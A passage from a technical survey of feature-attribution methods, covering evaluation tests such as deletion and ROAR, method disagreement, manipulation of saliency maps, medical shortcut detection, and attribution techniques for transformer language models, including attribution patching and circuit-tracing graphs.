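The bound is often too loose to be useful. For the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, d/2 alone is about 75,000. The bound as stated also does not apply to integrated gradients, because no finite L exists for them. Adding a small, rapid ripple such as ε·sin(N·(x1 − x2)) barely changes the function, but on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it changes the attributions by εN and −εN. However, a direct calculation gives a similar limit for integrated gradients. Their difference from gradient × input is at most M/2 times the distance between input and baseline, times the largest change in any one feature. For x1·x2 at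 (1, 1), gradient × input gives (1, 1) and integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), so the difference equals this limit.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive and keep only linearity, along with a continuity condition. They begin with the simplest functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and let the user decide how to attribute these. Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many boxes, so the choice determines the attribution for the whole model. With two features, one such choice leads to

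a_1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy,

which is the average output when x1 keeps its actual value and the other feature varies evenly from 0 to 1.

At (1, 1), this gives (1, 1) for the running example, (0.75, 0.75) for (x1 + x2)/2 and (0.5, 0.5) for x1·x2. So it distinguishes three functions that get the same attributions from every symmetric, complete method. But the attributions no longer sum to anything meaningful, and every feature of a function that always outputs 5 gets an attribution of 5. The user also has to choose how to attribute the boxes, which is no easier to justify than the choice of a baseline or path.

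### The case for keeping completeness

Completeness gives attributions a common unit, which some users need. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain predictions of complications in surgery. Each patient signal supplies several features, and to preserve the total, the paper adds their attributions instead of averaging them. This choice can change how the signals rank. If one signal has ten features that contribute 0.1 each and another has a single feature that contributes 0.5, the sums are 1 and 0.5, but the averages are 0.1 and 0.5.

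Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also defend the axioms, but they think it unlikely that a single best method exists. They point out that in cost sharing, no method can satisfy every desirable property. In their view, the less common axioms show when integrated gradients is the better choice, and other properties may favour other methods.

A defender can also answer the 2024 theorem by saying that completeness was meant to account for the difference in output between the input and a baseline, not to describe small changes near the input. The theorem does not show that this account is wrong. This is a good defence of a method used for accounting, but not of a map used to give recourse or to find features the model should ignore.

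Even when the goal is to account for a total, giving each feature a single number can mislead. Suppose an insurance premium starts at 600 dollars, and past claims and young age each multiply it by 1.5. A customer with both pays 1,350 dollars, 750 more than a customer with neither. Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign 375 dollars to each factor, but without the past claims the customer would pay 900 dollars, saving 450 rather than 375. The insurer could instead list 300 dollars for past claims, 300 for age and 150 for the combination. These amounts still add up to 750, and the customer can see that removing either factor also removes the 150.

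## How are attribution maps tested, and do they help people find faults?

Suppose a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map marks the branch the bird is sitting on. The network may have relied on the branch, in which case the map has exposed a fault, or it may have relied on the bird and the attribution method failed. A map that marks the bird is just as ambiguous, because the network may still have relied on the branch.

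| | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|
| **Network relies on the bird** | Map marks the bird | Map may mark the branch |
| **Network relies on the branch** | Map marks the branch | Map may mark the bird |

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Unifying VXAI* to show why looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. Checking a map against the correct answer would require knowing how the network reached its prediction, and people use attribution methods because they don't know this. Researchers have proposed substitutes for this check. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups.

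Researchers also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect. An explanation can have one without the other. Tests that check whether a map falls on the named object mainly measure plausibility, because a network can recognise an object by its surroundings.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels in order of their attribution, highest first, and runs the network again after each step. If the map ranks the pixels well, the class score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-rated pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. Each test produces a curve of class score against the fraction of pixels removed or restored, and a good map has a small area under the curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

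If removing a feature means setting it to 0, then for the score S = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 at (1, 10), removing x1 lowers the score by 2 and removing x2 lowers it by 5. Ranking the features by these contributions puts x2 first, while ranking them by gradient puts x1 first.

| Ranking | Start | One feature removed | Both removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution (x2 first) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Gradient (x1 first) | 7 | 5 | 0 | 4.25 |

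The contributions do better because the test measures the effect of setting features to zero. The gradient still correctly describes the effect of small changes, which the test doesn't measure. In the running example at (1, 1), the output stays at 1 when either input is removed and drops to 0 when both are, so a deletion test cannot distinguish between rankings.

A more general objection is that an image with many missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced their ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks that they trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.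 The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-rated pixels with the average colour. Repeat this for several fractions, from 10% to 90%.
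3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means that the attribution found more of the informative pixels.

They tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each condition. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet and Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes.

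| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Food-101, leaving accuracy at 83.14%. The two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, use noisy copies of the image like SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients.

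The basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, so pixels with strongly negative slopes came last and stayed in the image. When they squared the values first, the same methods did slightly better than random. The table is therefore unfair to the usual saliency maps, which take the absolute value.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network may use different features from the original. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried any signal. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the informative features were being removed, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone.

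They count this as a success for retraining, but the 12 features mattered to the original model. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel it, as f = x1 − x2 did earlier. Removing them therefore disrupts that model. ROAR shows which features hold information about the label, and these can differ from the features a particular network uses.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features cause a related problem. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original network used only one of them.

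### An advantage for blurry maps

Integrated gradients also did poorly on ROAR with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concludes that satisfying axioms such as completeness doesn't guarantee that a method highlights the most important features. That may be true, but a ROAR score also depends on the shape of the removed region.

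*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a hint of this on the same images. Grad-CAM and the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, which both produce smooth maps, did slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's maps removed the difference.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by either blurring each finished map or replacing each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and taking the largest nearby value improved it in 74. On ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's distortions, the counts were 78 and 76. Many of the improvements were small, and Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth, did not clearly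 benefit.

An experiment with photographs of birds suggests the reason. Retrained networks were still 62% accurate after Song and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels, but only 5% accurate after they removed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area. A network can largely fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not when the whole bird is missing.

This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. This difference probably explains some of the gap in the table, though nobody has measured how much.

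### Matching the test to the question

Deletion tests usually follow the score of one class, which is the wrong measure for a map that compares two classes. Suppose the body and the eyes of a dog are features with value 1, and the scores are

husky = 5·body + 2·eyes, shih-tzu = 5·body.

The dog's body contributes most of the network's "husky" score, but only the eyes raise that score above the one for "shih-tzu". A map explaining why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" should therefore mark only the eyes. An ordinary deletion test would penalise that map for leaving out the body.

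Elisha and colleagues propose four tests of attribution maps. To compare two classes, they remove the pixels that the map marks and measure how the difference between the two classes' probabilities changes. The other tests cover groups of classes, with questions such as "Why car?", "Why car and not truck?" and "Why sports car and not other cars?"

In a comparison of ten methods on four networks and three image sets, the choice of test affected the ranking. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, integrated gradients beat SHAP on ordinary deletion, scoring 18.45 against SHAP's 20.29 (lower is better). SHAP did better on the two-class test, scoring 15.91 against 13.48 (higher is better). A method that integrates gradients over several layers of the network came first on both tests.

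The new tests share some weaknesses with the older ones. They black out pixels without retraining the network, although Elisha and colleagues saw similar trends with blur and noise. Their best method came only third on an existing test for comparisons between classes. They take this as a sign that the test is flawed, partly because the method's maps look focused. But this judges the test by how the maps look, which is what tests are meant to avoid.

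### How often methods disagree

Users who cannot tell which map is right may apply several methods to see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attributions. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

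Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both rankings. If one method's top three are age, prior crimes and sex, and another's are prior crimes, age and race, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

One study compared four gradient methods with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the input.

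| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Criminal records, 7 features | Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other |
| News articles, top 11 words | Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods |
| Photographs, single pixels | Rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 |
| Photographs, whole regions | Rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 |

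The two pairs in the first row match the distinction between local sensitivity and contribution. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the methods measuring different things, and Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes little sense. The figure of 0.001 also overstates the practical problem, since two grainy maps can mark the same dog while ranking its individual pixels quite differently. But a user who sees only two conflicting lists of features cannot tell whether they conflict for either of these reasons.

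In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of attributions for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were based on intuition about the features. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way of resolving the conflict, and only 14% suggested measuring faithfulness.

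When two attribution maps disagree, choosing the one that matches intuition is risky if the purpose is to find unexpected behaviour. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns that doing so introduces confirmation bias. It advises radiologists to consult validation data, report large conflicts to the vendor or technical team, and make their own clinical judgement without deferring to either map.

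*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains networks so that attribution methods agree more. This may reduce confusion for users, but agreement does not show that the methods are right. In the running example at (1, 1), the gradient, gradient × input and DeconvNet all give the same uninformative answer, (0, 0).

### Changing the map without changing the prediction

A single method can also produce different maps for two images that look the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. In one photograph of a truck, their changes moved the brightest part of each map to a cloud above the truck.

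Even random changes had a large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-rated pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

The running example shows how this can happen:

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.49) | 0.98 | (1, 1) | (0.49, 0.49) |
| (0.51, 0.51) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

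The gradient changes completely where the ReLU switches off, but integrated gradients barely change because they average the gradient over the whole line from the baseline to the input. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, though still far from immune.

Both gradients in the table are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that their maps accurately describe the network's slopes at each image, and that the slopes themselves are unstable. But a doctor looking at a scan wants an explanation that also holds for an almost identical scan.

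Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced maps of their own choosing. Let h(x) be the map for an image x, g(x) the network's outputs and t the desired map. They searched for an altered image x̃ that minimises

‖h(x̃) − t‖² + γ · ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖².

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs the same. In one example, the map for a photograph spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The experiments covered six methods, including guided backpropagation and LRP, with 100 images each. The perturbations were hardly visible, and the predicted class never changed.

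Their explanation for gradient maps is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, where the direction changes abruptly.

This also suggests a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the rounded version described earlier, SoftPlus, but only when computing the map. They prove that the direction of the gradient can then change by at most

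β · C · d,

where d is the distance travelled along the surface, C depends on the network's weights and β sets how sharp the rounded corner is. Lowering β to about 1 largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed a separate run of the network for every noisy copy. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found this considerably harder.

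Ghorbani and colleagues suggest changing the network instead of the map, by limiting its nonlinearity during training or by restricting its inputs to a few coarse values.

### The horse and the source tag

Despite these problems, attribution maps have exposed real faults. A network that reaches the right answer through an irrelevant cue is often called a "Clever Hans" predictor. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's facial expressions, and he could not answer when he could not see the person's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

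In the best-known example from image classification, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to examine a classifier that seemed to recognise horses well. The maps highlighted a line of text naming the picture's source, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had this text. Removing it stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car as a horse.

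This is strong evidence because the last two steps don't depend on the map. LRP was used to find where to look, and changing the image confirmed the suspicion. The case was also favourable because the tag was visible, it covered a small area, and anyone who saw it marked would know it had nothing to do with horses.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Many misleading cues are harder to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted artificial cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them. They therefore knew what a good explanation should reveal, which researchers don't know for real networks. They then tested whether attribution maps, explanations based on concepts, and explanations based on influential training images would reveal the cue to someone who did not know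 what to look for.

None of the three types was effective, and the results were especially poor for cues such as a blurred background. A map can mark the background but cannot show that the blur is what matters. Attribution maps also suggested that networks relied on a planted cue when they did not. A user might therefore miss a real fault and spend time on one that does not exist.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It finds that explanations often do contain information about a network's reliance on a planted cue, but in forms that people are unlikely to notice. A computer program might be able to use that information.

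An earlier paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), tested whether people could use attribution maps to identify defective image classifiers. Participants failed to identify them from the maps and relied mainly on the classifiers' predictions. In a separate test without participants, the maps showed that a network was using the background, but they could not be used to reliably identify training images with wrong labels.

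Studies of whether people like or trust a map do not show whether it helps them find faults. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, studied 65 people but did not measure whether they would notice a fault. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with any explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

### Medical images

Medical imaging networks have had many faults that a useful map should reveal. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, networks that detect a collapsed lung have relied on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network may do well in testing and then fail on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Other networks have recognised pneumonia and COVID-19 partly from signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine, and some mammography networks have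 learned characteristics of one manufacturer's equipment.

A radiologist who saw a chest drain marked on an attribution map would recognise the problem, as with the source tag on the horse photographs. The influence of a portable machine or a manufacturer may be spread across the whole image, so it is more like the blurred background.

The review warns most strongly about maps that are plausible but unfaithful. If a map marks the lesion that a radiologist would have chosen, its appearance does not show whether the network used that lesion. Comparing maps with experts' markings therefore cannot establish faithfulness. A high score on such a comparison, like the one Kapishnikov and colleagues made for retina scans, is useful if the map is meant to direct a doctor's attention to disease. But if a network relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, a faithful map should mark the drain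 and would score badly against a radiologist's outline of the lung.

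## How are attributions computed in large language models?

Researchers designed most of the methods described so far for images. A large language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An attribution for that prediction gives each earlier token a number that measures how much that token mattered to the predicted token's score.

Tokens are discrete and cannot change by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, so the model's output score has no gradient with respect to the token itself. Gradient methods instead use the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They multiply the gradient for each number by the difference between that number and a baseline value, then add the products to get one attribution per token. Integrated gradients also needs inputs between the baseline and the actual text. Hanna, Pezzelle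 and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that these can be made only by blending embeddings, so the method relies on inputs that usually match no real text.

Text also has no natural equivalent of a black image. The baseline can be a vector of zeros, the embedding of a meaningless token, or a second sentence that differs in one respect. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". With the second sentence as the baseline, the attributions explain why the model predicts "are" rather than "is". The attribution for "cabinet" is zero because the word is the same in both sentences.

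### The transformer in brief

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. This list starts as the token's embedding. Each layer has two main blocks, which read the stream and add their results to it. The attention block brings in information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, using weighted sums and units similar to ReLUs. Normalisation layers divide the numbers in the stream by a measure of their overall size. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

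An attention block contains several heads. Each head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it can draw on. It compares the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to add up the values:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = A·V.

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. If a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values 4 and 8, its output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5.

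Unlike the weights of a convolutional filter, attention weights depend on the input text, so an attention head multiplies two signals that both come from the input. Gradient × input counts their product twice. If the weight is 0.75 and the value is 4, the product is 3, but the method attributes 3 to each, for a total of 6. Normalisation causes the opposite error, because doubling every number in the residual stream hardly changes the normalised result, so the attributions sum to nearly zero.

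### Relevance rules for attention

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to these operations. Its rule for a product gives half of the relevance to each factor, as Shapley values do. If the output in the example above has a relevance of 5, the first token's part is 3, so its weight and value get 1.5 each. The second token's part is 2, so its weight and value get 1 each.

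The relevance of the attention weights then passes back through the softmax. If x_i is the score of token i, s_i its softmax weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, the score receives

x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j).

Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the weights have relevances of 1 and 0, the first score gets 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax gives equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero. However, the split depends on where the zero point of the scores is set, as in gradient × input. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances to 0.36 and −0.12.

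The rule for normalisation treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance back unchanged. Activation functions also pass it back unchanged, and linear layers use the ε rule. All of these steps can run in one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies the method to forecasting models, writes the result as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

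Products and normalisation preserve the total relevance, apart from a tiny amount lost to ε. The softmax and the linear layers' biases absorb some of it. Achtibat and colleagues regard this absorbed relevance as preserved, because they count a bias as an extra neuron. But the tokens' attributions need not add up to the predicted token's score, so the method does not satisfy completeness. An earlier version by Ali and colleagues (2022) treats the attention weights as constants, which preserves more of the total but passes no relevance back to the queries and keys that determined where the head attended.

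### How well the rules work

Achtibat and colleagues ran two deletion tests, one starting with the most relevant tokens and one with the least relevant. A larger area between the two curves means a better ranking. The first two columns below give this area for LLaMa 2-7b. The last column gives the share of questions for which Mixtral 8x7b's highest-rated token was in the marked answer.

| Method | Wikipedia, next word | Film reviews | Top token in the answer |
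|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 7.85 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 9.79 | 1.61 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.96 |

Gradient × input barely beat random rankings on the first two tests, so the multiplied signals matter in practice. AttnLRP did best on all three, but the last column measures plausibility, since the model may also have used words outside the marked answer. A second measure for Mixtral was the overlap between positively rated tokens and the answer. On this measure, a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time scored 0.83 and AttnLRP scored 0.72. Such methods need a separate run for every token. KernelSHAP needed too much computation to run on the language models.

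Later work found gaps in how researchers apply relevance propagation to transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations skipped the MLP blocks, so two papers that both report results for "LRP" may have tested different calculations. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that existing versions ignore positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the sequence. This breaks conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to a token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need to adapt the rules to each new architecture, using a method that works on the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients.

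### Long reasoning texts

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so a word in the question can affect the answer directly or through the reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains this for models that read both images and text. Its method scores the direct contribution of every token to every later one, and accounts for both the direct and the indirect effects on the answer.

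Suppose a word in the question contributes 0.2 to the answer directly and 0.5 to a reasoning token, which contributes 0.6 to the answer. If contributions multiply along a path, the indirect route adds 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.5. An attribution that counts only direct effects would give the word 0.2. *Tokengeist* (2026) similarly traces contributions recursively through multi-turn conversations, and can use any of several attribution methods for the individual steps.

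*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's reasoning into units and estimates how much each one affects the probability of later ones. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. On five data sets and four reasoning models, its attributions were more faithful than those of alternative methods in tests that altered the text.

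Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, attribute a different output, the score that a reward model gives to a piece of reasoning. They multiply gradients by differences between embeddings to estimate how the score would change if each token were replaced, one at a time, with a meaningless token. Using these estimates as token-level rewards to train a language model improved its reasoning. This suggests that the estimates are useful on average, but it doesn't test whether the estimate for any particular token is right.

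Memory can limit which texts researchers study. For most of its models, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) computed attributions only for reasoning that both fitted in memory and gave better results than answering without reasoning. These attributions may not represent very long texts, or cases where the reasoning made no difference.

### Attribution to internal components

Relevance propagation also assigns a relevance score to every neuron it passes through. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Achtibat and colleagues found that a neuron that responded to texts about cold stood out in the prediction "Arctic" by Phi-1.5, a small model. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, this result does not show how much the cold neuron mattered.

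Activation patching is a cleaner test. It replaces one component's activation with its value from a different sentence. In a common example, a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the altered sentence, a third name replaces the second "John", so the model no longer rates "Mary" as more likely than "John". If patching in an attention head's activation from the altered sentence makes "Mary" less likely relative to "John", that head helps to produce the answer.

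Each swap needs its own run, and even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between components. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z,

where z is the activation for the original sentence, z′ its value for the altered one, and L the output of interest, such as Mary's lead.

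This estimate fails under saturation. In the running example, the ReLU's input z is −1 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 0). Replacing −1 with 1 lowers y from 1 to 0, but the estimated effect is 0.

### Repairing the estimate

Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over blends of the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. They use five steps. In the running example, the slope is −1 at two of the five points and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in z gives −0.8, close to the true effect of −1. But the method blends the input embeddings and then multiplies the average gradient by a component's overall change, so the proof that integrated gradients are complete does not apply to components.

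On each of six tasks with GPT-2 small, the method's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of true swaps, while the correlation for ordinary attribution patching was lower. However, the errors were not consistently smaller, and the ranking of all connections was slightly worse. The main improvement was at the top of the ranking, where the new scores agreed better with true swaps on the few dozen most important connections.

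This matters because researchers use the scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections meant to reproduce the model's behaviour. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from the altered sentence. In the task of matching verbs to subjects, no circuit selected by ordinary attribution patching with fewer than 1,000 connections worked. The method had given too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for the task. In the task with Mary and John, both methods' circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen with true swaps recovered more than 80%.

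In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation, which requires no extra passes. They compared both estimates with true swaps on 100 prompts like the one about Mary and John. Each cell shows the correlation with the true swaps, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Component | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
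|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753, 0.968 | 0.740, 0.853 | 0.391, 0.769 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.395, 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.471, 0.622 |

The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 highlighted in the paper's abstract is the largest in the 24 comparisons. RelP did better in all but one, but its correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the method may not work as well on larger models. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be perfect even if every estimate were twice the true effect.

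Much of the gain probably comes from how the relevance rules handle normalisation, since they treat its divisor as constant. These rules would not fix the running example, because they also pass nothing back through a ReLU that is off.

### Attribution graphs

The methods above score components separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that shows how components affect one another in producing a prediction. Because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, the researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units, called features, are usually easier to interpret, and at most a few hundred are active for a typical token.

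The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly. When it replaced them in an 18-layer research model, the model produced its original next token for only 50% of the test prompts. The prompts excluded easy cases, where the original model was more than 80% confident.

For a particular prompt, the method therefore makes two corrections. It adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the imitation, as an "error node". It also fixes the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation at the values they had for that prompt. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input is now a weighted sum of the active features, tokens and error nodes before it. The edge from a source s to a target feature t is

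A_st = a_s · w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the total weight of all direct routes from s to t. This is the weight × value of a linear score, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model answers "DAG". The attribution graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from those features to the answer. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

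### What the completeness score measures

An error node has no incoming edges, and nobody knows what it represents. The edges into a feature sum to its input whether or not some come from error nodes, so completeness in the earlier sense holds automatically. Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score instead measures how much of the graph is explained. It averages the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, ignoring signs and giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. A stricter "replacement score" counts only the influence that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens.

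Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% from tokens and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63. The completeness score is about 0.81, the average of 0.9 and 0.7 with weights of 1 for the output and 0.9 for the feature.

One published graph, for a sentence ending in "telephone", scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. It therefore leaves about a fifth of the weighted inputs and two fifths of the influence on the output unexplained. Removing minor nodes makes a graph easier to read but leaves more unexplained. In a graph for another prompt, reducing the number of nodes from 236 to 55 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Graphs can explain much less when the text is unusual. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost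 all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

### What the graphs leave out

Neither score measures the effect of what the method holds fixed, including the attention weights. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features on the letter B in the question but did not show why the model chose B, because the model had made that choice through its attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

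The graphs also show only active features by default. In the running example at (1, 1), the ReLU is off, so a graph would attribute the output of 1 to the constant and show neither input. The same problem arises in language models when known names suppress a feature that would otherwise make the model decline to answer.

The corrected model may also reach the same output by a different route from the original. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. In a broader test, changes to the two models had fairly similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better at suggesting short causal chains than at predicting a change's effects many layers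 later.

Attribution graphs can be useful even when they are incomplete. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs for individual reasoning steps and found that this structure was highly predictive of errors.

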